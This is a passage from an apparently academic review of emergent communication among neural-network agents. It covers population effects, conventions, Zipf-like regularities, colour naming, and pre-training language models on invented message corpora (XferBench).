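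| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

In the last row, speakers periodically learned to copy the messages of the most successful speaker in a small group. This helped on both sets, though not enough to beat the best single pair on objects. Topographic similarity did not predict accuracy on new photographs in any of these games. Accuracy correlated more strongly, at above 0.90, with how well new listeners could use the messages for other tasks, such as identifying the person in the photograph.

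Rita, Strub and colleagues suspected that the agents were too alike. They first confirmed, in a reconstruction game with 256 objects, that none of their four measures of the code improved as the population grew. They then varied the agents' learning speeds by changing the probability that each agent's weights were updated after a round. With two speakers and two listeners, the ratio of the speakers' speed to the listeners' mattered, but the absolute speeds hardly did. Codes were more structured and consistent, and worked better on new objects, when speakers learned faster than listeners.

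A listener that learns very fast can interpret any code almost perfectly, which removes the co-adaptation loss and the pressure towards structure that the loss creates. When the listener learns slowly, the speaker has to look for messages that the listener can already interpret.

When Rita and colleagues drew each agent's learning speed at random, population size did have an effect. As the number of speakers grew from 2 to 20 (with as many listeners), topographic similarity rose by 22% on average and the speakers came to agree almost completely, although accuracy on new objects stayed about the same. Results also varied less between runs, as they do in Raviv's larger groups. But these populations never did better than the best setting with two speakers and two listeners. A larger population is more likely to include a very slow listener, and by the law of large numbers its average speed varies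 less. Size therefore matters here because it changes the mix of learning speeds, and Rita and colleagues concede that it is unclear what learning speed corresponds to in people.

### Why speakers need not agree

*Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) explains why population size alone does so little. If every listener trains with every speaker for long enough, each listener converges on the best possible interpretation of messages from a single imaginary speaker whose policy is the average of all the speakers' policies. The population's reward therefore has the same form as the reward for one pair, however many agents there are.

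Speakers have to share a code only when there are too few messages for each to have their own, because listeners just need each message to mean one thing, whoever sends it. In the four-object game, two symbols give four messages, so the speakers can all succeed only by sharing one code. Four symbols give 16 messages, so four speakers could each use four of their own, and the listeners would learn all four codes and never lose. A channel with trillions of messages has room for a private code for every speaker.

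Michel and colleagues placed 20 speaker-listener pairs in a ring and trained each agent only with its neighbours. On ImageNet, agents succeeded 97.1% of the time with their training partners but 5.4% of the time with agents they had not trained with. Their remedy, partitioning, treats one speaker and one listener as a single agent and trains the listener only on its own speaker's messages. The speaker still earns rewards from its neighbours' listeners, but those listeners no longer adapt to it, so it has to move towards their codes. Partitioning raised success with unfamiliar agents to 96.2%.

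The remedy was weaker on objects made of attributes, where success with strangers rose only from 7.8% to 40.4%. Even on ImageNet, the agents understood one another although their messages differed. The messages of neighbouring speakers had a similarity of 0.40, on a scale where identical messages score 1. In fully connected populations, partitioning also restored an effect of population size. Topographic similarity was about ten points (out of 100) higher with 20 pairs than with 5, while under ordinary training it was about 30 with either 3 or 20 pairs.

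### Agents that both speak and listen

In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues argue that three choices in earlier work prevent researchers from studying how conventions spread through a community. The first is dividing agents into speakers and listeners, although people are both. The second is that many populations have only two agents. The third is that some agents share gradients or internal representations, which people cannot do.

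In their reference game, any agent can take either role, and each uses the same weights for both. As in the standard design, a dot product (here scaled by a constant) measures how well a symbol fits a candidate. To choose its one symbol from a vocabulary of 100, the speaker computes

δ(w) = sim(target, w) − log Σ exp sim(distractor, w),

summed over the distractors, and favours symbols with a high δ. If one symbol fits the target at 4 and the only distractor also at 4, its δ is 0. A symbol that fits them at 3 and 1 has a δ of 2, so the speaker prefers it, although it fits the target less well. The listener picks the candidate that best fits the symbol.

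Both agents update their weights after every round, using only what they saw, the symbol and the outcome. The speaker learns by REINFORCE, with no update after a failure. The listener has two losses. The first is the usual cross-entropy on the target. The second, the imitation loss, is

−log π_L(w | scene, target),

where π_L is the listener's own policy as a speaker and w is the symbol it has just heard. Lowering this loss makes the listener more likely to use that symbol itself when it next has to describe such a target. It has a weight of 0.2, against 1 for the first loss.

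Toquebiau and colleagues measure conventionality as the probability that two randomly chosen agents use the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. If nine of ten agents use one symbol and the tenth uses another, conventionality is (9 × 8)/(10 × 9) = 80%. They trained ten agents for two million rounds on each of four datasets and compared them with agents that didn't imitate and with a population of five permanent speakers and five permanent listeners. Each cell gives success, then conventionality.

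| Dataset (candidates) | Both roles, imitation | Both roles, no imitation | Fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorReference, colour patches (3) | 99.1% / 93.2% | 99.5% / 76.5% | 97.4% / 5.8% |
| ManyNames, objects in photographs (2) | 99.6% / 94.1% | 99.1% / 53.8% | 97.9% / 1.6% |
| CelebA, faces (10) | 97.4% / 82.7% | 98.6% / 68.4% | 88.5% / 13.8% |
| MSCOCO, everyday scenes (10) | 96.5% / 81.9% | 97.9% / 66.5% | 82.6% / 10.1% |

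The last two columns give the fairest test of the first criticism, since neither population imitates. Agents that took both roles agreed on a symbol 54% to 77% of the time, while permanent speakers agreed at most 14% of the time. Imitation increases agreement further but cannot replace taking both roles. When the researchers gave permanent listeners the same imitation loss on CelebA, conventionality rose only from 13.8% to 18.9%. Imitation also slightly lowers success on three of the four datasets.

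Agreement barely changed with population size. With the same number of rounds per agent on ManyNames, conventionality was 91.2% for 10 agents, 91.6% for 100 and 92.0% for 1,000, while success fell from 99.0% to 95.9%. The method therefore scales, but the result doesn't reproduce the human finding that larger groups have more regular languages, because one-symbol messages have no grammar that could become regular.

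Toquebiau and colleagues also tested whether conventional codes are easier to learn. They trained populations of 100 agents on ColorReference with different weights on imitation until the agents reached 95% success, then added a new agent as a listener. The new agent needed about 10,000 rounds to reach 95% when the population had not imitated, and fewer than 5,000 with the full imitation weight of 1. Imitation could speed up learning because more agents use the same symbols or because there are fewer symbols to learn. In the ten-agent populations on this dataset, about 9 symbols made up 95% of use with imitation, compared with about 20 without it. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Doing so would require codes of equal size that differ only in how widely agents share them.

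The results support the criticism of fixed roles, which remove a pressure towards a common code, but such a code can still arise without that pressure. Fixed-role speakers agreed 80.5% of the time on CelebA when the vocabulary had 10 symbols and 6.1% when it had 500, as Michel and colleagues' analysis would predict. However, ten symbols were too few to play the game well. Rita and colleagues also found close agreement among fixed-role speakers in their game of 256 objects, even with a very large channel.

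Toquebiau and colleagues did not test their other two criticisms, since they trained no two-agent population and no agents with shared gradients. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) provide some evidence on two-agent populations. After training, they had each agent play against itself, which succeeds only if the agent understands the messages it sends. Two agents trained together did well with each other but not with themselves, because each had developed its own code and the other had adapted to it. With three or more agents, a shared code emerged. There is no comparable test for shared gradients, so the claim that they damage conventions still rests on an argument from how people learn.

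## Do invented codes share the statistical regularities of human vocabularies?

The vocabularies of unrelated languages share statistical regularities that nobody designed. Frequent words tend to be short, a few words make up much of what people say, and categories divide up the world efficiently. If neural networks that invent a code arrive at the same regularities, the causes may lie in communication itself rather than in the human body or brain.

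### Word length

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf noticed that the more often people use a word, the shorter it tends to be. Every human language that researchers have checked follows this pattern, called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Zipf explained it by least effort, since short words are easier to produce and shortening the most common words saves the most effort.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether networks do the same. They used a reconstruction game with 1,000 inputs that had no internal structure, so each was like the meaning of a separate word. The r-th most common input appeared with probability proportional to 1/r, so the first appeared 13% of the time and the last a thousandth as often. Messages could be up to 30 symbols long, including the end-of-message symbol.

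With an alphabet of 40, the code with the shortest average length gives the most common input the end symbol alone, the next 39 inputs one symbol plus the end symbol, and the other 960 inputs two symbols plus the end symbol. Weighted by how often each input occurs, the average length is 0.134 × 1 + 0.438 × 2 + 0.428 × 3 ≈ 2.29. The thousand most common English words average 3.68 letters on the same measure. The networks' messages averaged 29.40 symbols, and the most frequent inputs had the longest messages. In a test against 100,000 random reassignments of the messages to the inputs, the networks' code was significantly longer than chance for alphabets of up to 40 symbols.

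To find out why trained speakers produce long messages, Chaabouni and colleagues examined untrained networks. An untrained speaker chooses every symbol, including the end symbol, with equal probability, so it has no preference for long messages. An untrained listener, however, can tell long messages apart more easily, because its internal vectors for the trained speakers' messages are further apart than its vectors for human words or the optimal code. The reward did not penalise length, so it did not counteract the listener's bias towards long messages.

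The researchers then added a penalty of 0.5 per symbol to the loss. The average length fell to 7.22 and the code followed the law of abbreviation, but training was slower and fewer runs succeeded. With very large penalties, the players never developed a working code.

In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) tested which symbols in the long messages mattered. They replaced one symbol at a time with a random one and checked whether the listener's answer changed. On average, only 3.3 of about 30 symbols affected the answer, and these came at the very end. Without the symbols that the listener didn't use, the messages followed the law of abbreviation and were shorter than human words, so those symbols accounted for the entire reversal of the law.

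An ordinary listener answers only after the last symbol, so the speaker gains nothing by putting information early. Rita and colleagues built an "impatient" listener that guesses after every symbol. For a message of n symbols, its loss is the average over all these guesses:

(1/n) Σₖ −log ρ(x | m₁ … mₖ).

A message that identifies the object at its second symbol has a much lower loss than one that does so at its twenty-eighth. The speaker is also made "lazy" by a penalty for each symbol, equal to the players' accuracy raised to the power of 45 and divided by 10. The penalty is about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and 0.064 at 99%, so the players can try long messages at first and are pushed to shorten them only once they have a working code.

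The table gives the average message length over all 1,000 inputs, first counting them equally and then weighting them by frequency. If frequent inputs have shorter messages, the weighted average is lower.

| Code | Inputs counted equally | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary players | 29.6 | 29.91 |
| Lazy speaker and impatient listener | 5.49 | 3.78 |
| Four human languages (average) | 5.46 | 3.55 |
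| Optimal code | 2.96 | 2.29 |

With impatience alone, the law of abbreviation appeared but messages stayed at around 20 symbols. Laziness alone changed almost nothing. Because the useful symbols were at the end, shortening a message lowered accuracy, and lower accuracy removed the length penalty. This failure is specific to penalties that depend on accuracy, since the constant penalty in the 2019 experiment produced the law with an ordinary listener. Impatience moves the information to the front of the message, so the speaker can cut the rest without losing accuracy.

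The lazy and impatient players also used their symbols with frequencies close to those of letters in human languages. Rita and colleagues had not aimed for this, and equal frequencies would have allowed a more efficient code.

### Word frequency

Zipf's better-known law is that the r-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r, or more exactly to 1/(r + 2.7). A graph of frequency against rank on logarithmic scales is nearly a straight line, with a long tail of thousands of rare words.

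A tiny vocabulary can't have the long tail of rare words found in human languages. If the frequencies of ten symbols were exactly proportional to 1/r, where r is a symbol's frequency rank, the rarest would still make up 3.4% of symbols sent. With 10,000 symbols, the rarest would come up about once in 98,000. Boldt and Mortensen (2025) point out in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* that only one of eight systems in an earlier collection of invented codes used more than 70 different symbols.

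Boldt and Mortensen tried over a thousand settings of an ordinary reference game, looking for codes that best prepare a language model to learn human languages. The best codes had around 10,000 symbols available and used about 1,000 of them, but they did not follow Zipf's curve. The common symbols had similar frequencies, and beyond them frequency fell abruptly to almost zero. Boldt and Mortensen find this unsurprising because all the objects in their game were equally likely.

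In the word-length experiments, the researchers did choose input frequencies that followed Zipf's curve. Each input had its own message, so the message frequencies had to follow the curve too. Neither design can show that communication produces the curve. A game could test this only if word frequencies depended partly on how finely the speaker chose to divide up the inputs, and Chaabouni and colleagues left such games to later work.

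### Entropy

A code can use more symbols than it needs and still convey no more information than necessary. Most languages have separate words for grandmother and grandfather, but few distinguish the mother's mother from the father's mother, which would add a word and make communication only slightly more precise. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) studied whether networks' codes also limit the information they convey.

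Let X be what the speaker sees, Y what the listener already knows, M the message and T the correct answer. For players that always win and no longer choose at random,

H(X) ≥ H(M) ≥ H(M | Y) ≥ H(T | Y).

The message depends only on X, so it can't have more entropy than X. Knowing Y can't increase the average uncertainty about the message, and once Y is known, the message determines the answer, so the message must have at least as much entropy as the answer has given Y. Suppose the listener in the four-object game can already see the colour. The upper bound is then 2 bits and the lower bound 1 bit. The orderly code uses 2 bits, while a code with *aa* for circles and *bb* for squares uses 1. Both codes always win, so the reward does not favour the simpler one.

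In the first of two games, the speaker saw an eight-bit number and the listener saw some of its bits and had to output the whole number. Messages were single symbols from a vocabulary of 1,024. The speaker could always have sent all eight bits, but the entropy of the messages stayed close to the number of bits the listener lacked. In the second game, the speaker saw two handwritten digits. The 100 possible pairs were divided into between 2 and 100 classes, and the listener had to identify the pair's class. The entropy was again much closer to the minimum the task required than to the 10 bits the channel allowed. The usual entropy bonus can't have caused this result, because it rewards the speaker for varied messages.

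The exception was when the listener already saw the whole number. The messages then carried a good deal of information, but shuffling them made almost no difference to the listener's answers. The listener was barely using the messages, so nothing pushed the code towards simplicity.

Kharitonov and colleagues attribute the pressure towards low entropy to the discrete channel. In Gumbel-Softmax training, lower temperatures bring the blend of symbols closer to a single symbol, and they led to lower entropy. They also trained players on digits with randomly shuffled labels. Players can learn such labels only by memorising them, which requires passing a lot of information. Without a discrete channel, the players memorised nearly all the labels within 150 passes through the data. With Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 1, their accuracy was still below 20% after 200 passes. Sending more information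 through symbols takes more coordination because speaker and listener must agree on every additional distinction.

This helps explain why the agents in Bouchacourt and Baroni's study did not name the kinds of things in their photographs. Naming one of roughly 500 kinds takes about 9 bits, while comparing the brightness of two pictures takes far fewer.

In 411 randomly chosen settings of Boldt and Mortensen's game, more successful codes tended to have higher entropy (a correlation of 0.57), but many had far more entropy than their success required. This doesn't directly conflict with the entropy minimisation that Kharitonov and colleagues found, because Boldt and Mortensen measured the entropy of single symbols rather than whole messages, which were usually several symbols long. But the minimisation may still be weaker in larger games.

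### Colour names

Languages differ in how many colour words they have and where they draw the boundaries, but not without limit. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues described the limits as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In their model, the speaker has in mind a small cloud M of colours around the one it sees, and chooses a word W. The complexity of the vocabulary is I(M; W), the information that the word carries about the cloud. Its accuracy is I(U; W), where U is the colour that the listener has to work out. The best vocabularies minimise

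I(M; W) − β I(U; W), with β ≥ 1,

and a larger β gives more weight to accuracy. Plotting the best accuracy for each level of complexity gives a curve that no vocabulary can exceed. One word for everything lies on it, and so does a separate word for every shade. Human languages lie close to the curve, in a narrow range towards the simple end.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, used the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey, which records colour names in 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. The speaker saw one chip and sent one of 1,024 words, and the listener chose between that chip and a distractor. In the 60 successful runs, the vocabularies were as close as human ones to the curve that marks the highest possible accuracy at each level of complexity, and they had a similar range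 of complexity.

The game rewarded more precise vocabularies than the networks developed. Vocabularies built with a clustering algorithm let idealised players win every round, with a complexity of 3.12 to 5.39 bits depending on how similar the two chips could be. The networks' most successful vocabularies used 2.17 to 2.68 bits and won 95% to 99% of rounds. Discreteness also mattered. REINFORCE, which uses discrete symbols throughout training, gave the simplest vocabularies, while those trained with Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 10 were more complex and clearly inefficient. The agents in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020) also reached a near-optimal trade-off, although their listener had to reproduce the colour from the word alone.

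However, a colour vocabulary can be highly efficient without being human-like. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies by picking three to ten colour chips at random as the centres of colour words. All were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than the human ones. Yet 38% differed from every surveyed language at least as much as examples the researchers had chosen as clearly dissimilar.

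Carlsson and colleagues then applied the iterated-learning algorithm of Ren and colleagues, in which each new speaker learns the previous one's colour names and then plays the game. The resulting vocabularies were efficient and resembled human ones more than the random vocabularies did. They stayed within the human range of complexity even when 100 words were available. Neither teaching nor play alone gave this result as clearly. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compares human colour names with those of agents whose training objective includes informativeness and complexity as well as success. A match there is weaker evidence that the trade-off arises by itself, because the objective already includes it.

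### Starting from English colour words

In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) first trained players to copy English colour names from 15,434 rounds in which one person had successfully described one of three colour chips to another in a single word. The players then played the same game with new chips and trained with REINFORCE. The table shows results for players that could see all three chips in both stages. Words that cover a narrower range of colours are more informative. The last column gives the average distance between the centre of a word's colours and its centre in human use.

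| Players | Different words used | Informativeness | Distance from human meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After copying people | 12.7 | 3.23 | 20.3 |
| After copying and play | 34.5 | 2.60 | 47.3 |
| People | 49.0 | 2.78 | – |

Playing the game brought the vocabulary's size and informativeness closer to human levels but moved the words further from their English meanings. For a color chip that people called "sage", one speaker said "olive" before play and "purple" after. The players used narrower words when the three chips were similar, as people do, but the effect was a quarter as large as in people.

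*Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026) measures the convexity of colour categories. Human colour categories are roughly convex, meaning that if two shades are both green, the shades between them are green too. A word's score is the share of the smallest convex region around its colours that the word itself covers. People's colour words score only 0.32, so the measure is strict or noisy for real data. Players' words scored 0.60 after copying and 0.24 after play with a single listener.

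When the speaker played with 30 listeners in turn, convexity rose to 0.31, which fits the idea that a lone pair makes private agreements that a larger group does not share. But the words' distance from their English meanings also rose, from 39.7 to 49.2. Repeating rare colour names in the copying stage reduced this distance to 37.7. Zhang and colleagues consider 30 listeners with moderate repetition the most human-like combination overall. However, its convexity, 0.37, is above the human score, and its informativeness is further from the human value than with one listener.

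### Word order

English uses word order to show who does what, as in "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog". Latin marks the difference on the nouns, and its word order is freer. Languages tend to rely mainly on one method or the other. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, cite work by Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef and report that this trade-off also appears among neural players without any added bias. The reward partly explains this, since players that dropped both methods would lose rounds. The players in that work first learn a language supplied by the researchers and then play with it, so the result concerns how networks reshape a language rather than how they invent one. By contrast, the tendency for frequent words to be short did not appear until researchers added a pressure for it.

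### Same statistic, different cause

Two systems can share a statistic for different reasons. In the 1950s, Benoit Mandelbrot and George Miller pointed out that random typing also obeys the law of abbreviation. Suppose a monkey hits keys at random, one of which ends the word, and never reuses a word. With few keys, short words are the most likely, so they tend to come first and go to the most frequent meanings. Chaabouni and colleagues confirmed that this process follows the law with alphabets of 5 and 10 symbols, but not with 40. Since random typing can produce the law without any attempt to save effort, finding it in a human language does not by itself prove that speakers are saving effort.

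In a simulation, researchers can switch a suspected cause on and off while holding everything else fixed. Adding a penalty on message length makes networks that otherwise reverse the law of abbreviation follow it. Raising the Gumbel-Softmax temperature makes their colour vocabularies more complex, and adding listeners makes their colour categories more convex. These experiments show what produces a regularity in networks, which is stronger evidence than a match between network and human curves.

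However, a researcher who adds pressures until the statistics match has fitted the model to the result. Galke and Raviv list mismatches with human language in word length, compositional structure and the effect of population size, and researchers removed each one by changing the players or their training. A regularity that nobody was aiming for is better evidence. For example, the lazy and impatient players' symbol frequencies resemble those of letters.

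Applying a cause found in networks to people also requires experiments on people. For word length, Chaabouni and colleagues cite an experiment by Kanwal and colleagues in which people also preferred longer messages when length took no extra effort. In their 2021 study of colour, Chaabouni and colleagues propose experiments in which people communicate with continuously varying signals, such as drawings or whistles. If discrete symbols keep human colour vocabularies simple, people using continuous signals should develop more complex ones.

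## Can a corpus of invented messages stand in for human text?

Comparing word lengths or colour names tests one feature of a code at a time, while corpus transfer is meant to test the code as a whole. Researchers have a trained speaker describe many inputs, collect its messages into a corpus, and pre-train a small language model on them. They then fine-tune the model on a limited amount of human text and compare its loss with that of a model that started from random weights. If the messages share general patterns with human language, the pre-trained model should have the lower loss. The method could also be useful in practice, because a game can produce any amount of text and most of the world's languages have very little.

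The loss is the cross-entropy of predicting the next token, which may be a word, a fragment of a word or an invented symbol. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss when the loss uses natural logarithms. A loss of 5.43 gives a perplexity of 228, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 228 equally likely tokens.

The model is given the messages but not what they describe, which limits what the test can detect. In the four-object game, the orderly and scrambled codes use the same four messages equally often, so their corpora are indistinguishable. Neither contains a pattern to learn, because *a* and *b* are equally likely after either symbol. The colour-only code is the worst of the three for playing the game, but it is the only one with a pattern a language model could learn, because it uses only *aa* and *bb* and the second symbol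 is therefore always predictable.

### Messages against Spanish and brackets

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*. Their players won a reference game with 256 candidates, drawn from 2.8 million web photographs, using 15-symbol messages from a vocabulary of 4,035. The researchers pre-trained models on these messages and, for comparison, on Spanish Wikipedia and a synthetic language of balanced brackets. The synthetic language pairs every opening bracket with a matching closing one, as in "( [ ] )", and its many kinds of bracket occur with the frequencies of Spanish words. It has nesting and a realistic word distribution but no meaning. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia in one of ten languages, including Basque, Danish, Hebrew, Japanese and Urdu.

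Pre-training on 2 million tokens of messages lowered perplexity by 24.6% on average, more than pre-training on the same amount of Spanish did. At 5 million tokens the two were about equal in most languages, and with more text Spanish was better. Going from 2 to 30 million tokens lowered perplexity by a further 23.8% for Spanish but only 2.4% for the messages. The messages did at least as well as the brackets, except in Basque and Finnish with the larger corpora.

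Yao and colleagues suggest that the messages did better at first because they are simpler and more repetitive than an encyclopedia. The training schedule may also have contributed. Each model trained for 3,000 steps of 32 sequences, each 1,000 tokens long. That is 96 million tokens, or 48 passes through a 2-million-token corpus, so the Spanish models may have memorised much of their corpus.

To find out where the benefit came from, the researchers altered the messages in several ways. The table shows perplexity after pre-training on 15 million tokens.

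| Pre-training corpus | Romanian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Messages about photographs | 198 | 375 |
| The same messages, symbols shuffled within each | 211 | 383 |
| Messages about random vectors | 245 | 489 |
| Messages from an untrained speaker | 313 | 575 |

Yao and colleagues conclude from the third row that the messages have a sentence structure beyond the choice of symbols. That structure can't matter much for this test, because the shuffled messages kept 81% of the gain in Romanian and 89% in Hebrew. The fourth row is an average over three games, and in two of them the players failed to learn. In the third game, the players succeeded, and their messages about noise gave a perplexity of 388 in Hebrew, close to the 375 for messages about photographs. Success in the game seems to have mattered more than having something real to describe.

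A second task, captioning photographs, did depend on meaning. The researchers trained a model to produce the speaker's message for each photograph, then fine-tuned it to write English captions. With 5,000 captioned examples, this pre-training raised BLEU from 14.1 to 15.3, compared with 18.5 after pre-training on 2.8 million English captions. In a smaller version of the experiment, pre-training on shuffled messages or strings of brackets was worse than no pre-training, while the real messages still helped a little. This is better evidence that the messages carry something language-like, though the gains are small and almost disappear with the full set of about 500,000 captions.

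Yao and colleagues also compared 200 versions of their code, saved at different points in training and from games with different settings. Topographic similarity had almost no correlation with perplexity (0.03 for Romanian and 0.003 for Hebrew). The correlation was much stronger for success in the game (0.67 and 0.74) and for the ease of translating the messages into English captions (0.76 and 0.83). The four-object example suggests why topographic similarity predicts perplexity poorly. A perfectly compositional code for equally likely objects produces strings that look random to a language model.

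### Reusing the players' weights

An earlier approach reused the trained networks instead of their messages. Li, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation*, trained two speaker-listener pairs on a reference game with photographs. They then built a translation model from the listener of one pair, which had learned to turn messages into image-like vectors, and the speaker of the other, which had learned the reverse, and joined them with a small new layer called an adapter. During fine-tuning on translated sentences, a penalty kept the weights near the values learned in the game at first and then faded.

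The model's BLEU score for German to English rose from 6.41 to 12.81 with 1,000 sentence pairs, and from 22.09 to 28.50 with 29,000. However, the gains come partly from additions such as the adapter. For English to German with 500 pairs, an ordinary model scored 4.28. The score was 5.21 with the adapter alone, 6.48 with the game weights alone, and 8.44 with everything together. With 10,000 pairs, the adapter alone gave a higher score (16.90) than the game weights alone (16.33). The scores with few sentence pairs are also far too low for usable translation.

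It is unclear what the networks carried over from the game. Li and colleagues expected that knowledge of the visual world would produce larger gains on image captions than on their other test set, the parliamentary proceedings in Europarl, but they found no such difference.

Yao and colleagues directly compared fine-tuning the speaker itself on Romanian, which gave a perplexity of 655, with pre-training a new network of the same design on the speaker's messages, which gave 553. Without a figure for this small network trained on Romanian alone, it is unclear in either case whether the game helped. A clear practical advantage of corpus transfer is that the messages can train any kind of network. The perplexity of 198 in the table came from a Transformer, the design behind modern language models, while the speaker was a much simpler network.

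Researchers have also tested the messages in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train a language model on about as much text as a child hears. Its smallest track allows 10 million words. In *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM*, Jumelet, Langedijk and colleagues (2023) trained a model first on 2.7 million of Yao and colleagues' messages, a stage they call pre-pre-training, and then on the challenge's text. Its score rose by 0.7 points on a test of grammar and 1.4 on a test of language understanding, and fell by 0.1 on a test of how models generalise.

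These differences are small enough to come from the random seed alone. Two training runs without the messages, identical except for the seed, differed by 1.2 points on grammar and 1.9 on understanding. The researchers left the messages out of their final entry and recommend running more seeds.

### XferBench and a library of codes

Boldt and Mortensen turned corpus transfer into a standard test, *XferBench* (2024). It needs only a file of messages, so it works for almost any game with discrete symbols. The program trains a small version of the language model GPT-2, with about 60 million weights, on 15 million tokens of the corpus, repeating the corpus if it is shorter. It then resets the layers that connect the network to particular tokens, which erases what the model learned about individual symbols. Separate copies of the model each train on 2 million tokens of one of Yao and colleagues'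 ten languages. The score is the average loss on new text in those languages (lower is better).

| Pre-training corpus | Score |
|---|---|
| Chinese (best human language) | 5.18 |
| Hindi (worst human language) | 5.25 |
| Large reference game | 5.30 |
| Brackets with human word frequencies | 5.34 |
| Yao and colleagues' messages | 5.36 |
| Large reconstruction game | 5.36 |
| Small reference game | 5.37 |
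| None | 5.43 |
| Random tokens | 5.50 |

Pre-training on the best invented code gives about half the benefit of pre-training on Chinese, and the other codes give about a quarter. Yao and colleagues' messages lower perplexity by only about 7% here, compared with about 25% in their own experiments with the same ten languages. The benefit therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers split the text into tokens and train the model. Messages can be useful for pre-training even when the players rarely succeed at the game. The players in the large reconstruction game reproduced the whole object in only 0.014% of rounds, yet their messages scored as well as those of Yao and colleagues' players, who probably won more than 90%.

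Boldt and Mortensen checked the scores against a more practical task, translation from English to French. Across three ways of fine-tuning, the correlation between XferBench loss and translation quality ranged from −0.75 to −0.84, so corpora with a lower loss tended to lead to better translations. But the comparison between brackets and invented codes came out differently each time. When fine-tuning could change only the layers tied to particular tokens, all six invented codes beat both kinds of brackets. When it could change every layer but used less data and a lower learning rate, both kinds of brackets did well and five of the six invented codes did worse than no pre-training.

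To compare more codes, *ELCC* (2024), by the same two researchers, collects 73 corpora from seven published systems. Besides reference and reconstruction games, the collection covers navigation games and Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. Pre-training on most of the corpora gave slightly better results than no pre-training and much worse results than pre-training on human languages. The worst corpus came from a navigation game in which the players succeeded more than 90% of the time with messages that mostly repeated the same two symbols. The best came from Yao and colleagues' game, which had a vocabulary of thousands of symbols.

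Boldt and Mortensen also tested two supposed improvements to the game. In one, by Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman, the speaker must convey a concept that several pictures share, such as "red", rather than identify one picture. The other, by Chaabouni and colleagues, uses larger populations of agents. Neither raised the score much.

### Searching for the best game

If elaborate games don't help, perhaps researchers have been running ordinary ones with poor settings. Boldt and Mortensen tested this in 2025 with a plain reference game, in which one speaker and one listener communicate about lists of attributes and learn through Gumbel-Softmax. They varied ten settings, including the learning rate, network size, number of distractors, vocabulary and message length. Trying every combination of three values per setting would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 trials, or almost seven years on one processor at an hour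 per trial.

Instead, they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the earlier ones. The program divides the settings it has tried into a good group and a bad group, and estimates how probable any new setting would be in each. It then tries a setting that is much more probable in the good group than in the bad one. To save time, it scored each corpus on Danish alone, since the Danish loss predicts more than 95% of the variation in the full score.

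Four successive searches, totalling 1,171 trials, narrowed the ranges of the settings. The best game had objects with 11 attributes of six values each (about 363 million possible objects), 23 distractors, a vocabulary of 9,721 and messages of 16 symbols. Of these settings, vocabulary size showed the clearest trend. The researchers fixed the number of distractors before the last search, so 23 is a reasonable value rather than a precise optimum. The learning rate had the largest effect on the score, but its best value changes with the other settings.

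The three best corpora beat every earlier invented code on all ten languages taken together. They also beat Hindi but were far behind Mandarin, French and Arabic, the other human languages in the comparison.

Hindi is a weak baseline because of how the benchmark splits text into tokens. It uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges common pairs into longer tokens. When the researchers encoded the same text in three languages, Mandarin took 470,000 tokens, French 900,000 and Hindi 2.1 million. Every corpus supplies 15 million tokens, so the Hindi model learned from much less text. Hindi's symbol frequencies also had an entropy of only about 7 bits, compared with about 11 for other human languages. When the researchers started from characters instead of bytes, the three languages took similar numbers of tokens and scored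 almost identically, all about as poorly as Hindi had originally. The invented codes therefore beat a badly encoded corpus, which means much less than beating a human language.

### What a good score rewards

Across 411 randomly chosen settings, higher entropy of the symbol frequencies went with a lower loss (a correlation of −0.57). Success in the game was less strongly correlated with the loss (−0.40). Boldt and Mortensen think entropy limits how useful a corpus can be, because a model can't learn much from one that repeats a few symbols. But high entropy alone isn't enough, since messages from Yao and colleagues' untrained speaker had higher entropy than Spanish, and pre-training on them was worse than no pre-training. When Boldt and Mortensen searched directly for high entropy, which takes seconds to compute instead of close to an hour for the loss, they found good corpora but not the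 best ones.

They also argue that communication adds something beyond entropy. For a given score, human languages and invented codes tend to have about as little entropy as possible, while many of the artificial languages they generated from rules have more. This fits players' tendency to convey no more than the game requires. But the comparison was uneven, since they ran more than a thousand trials to optimise the game, while they changed the settings of the artificial languages one at a time.

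The same problem affects any explanation of why such a plain game did so well. The games it was compared with came from published experiments that weren't designed to score well on XferBench and usually had tiny vocabularies. The search therefore shows how much the settings matter, but not that a plain game is better than a richer one. The plain game did have the advantage of training in minutes, which allowed hundreds of trials, and most settings led to a working code. It may also be able to score higher. In a follow-up on a reduced version of the benchmark, replacing the players' recurrent network with an LSTM, another standard type, improved the score by a large margin.

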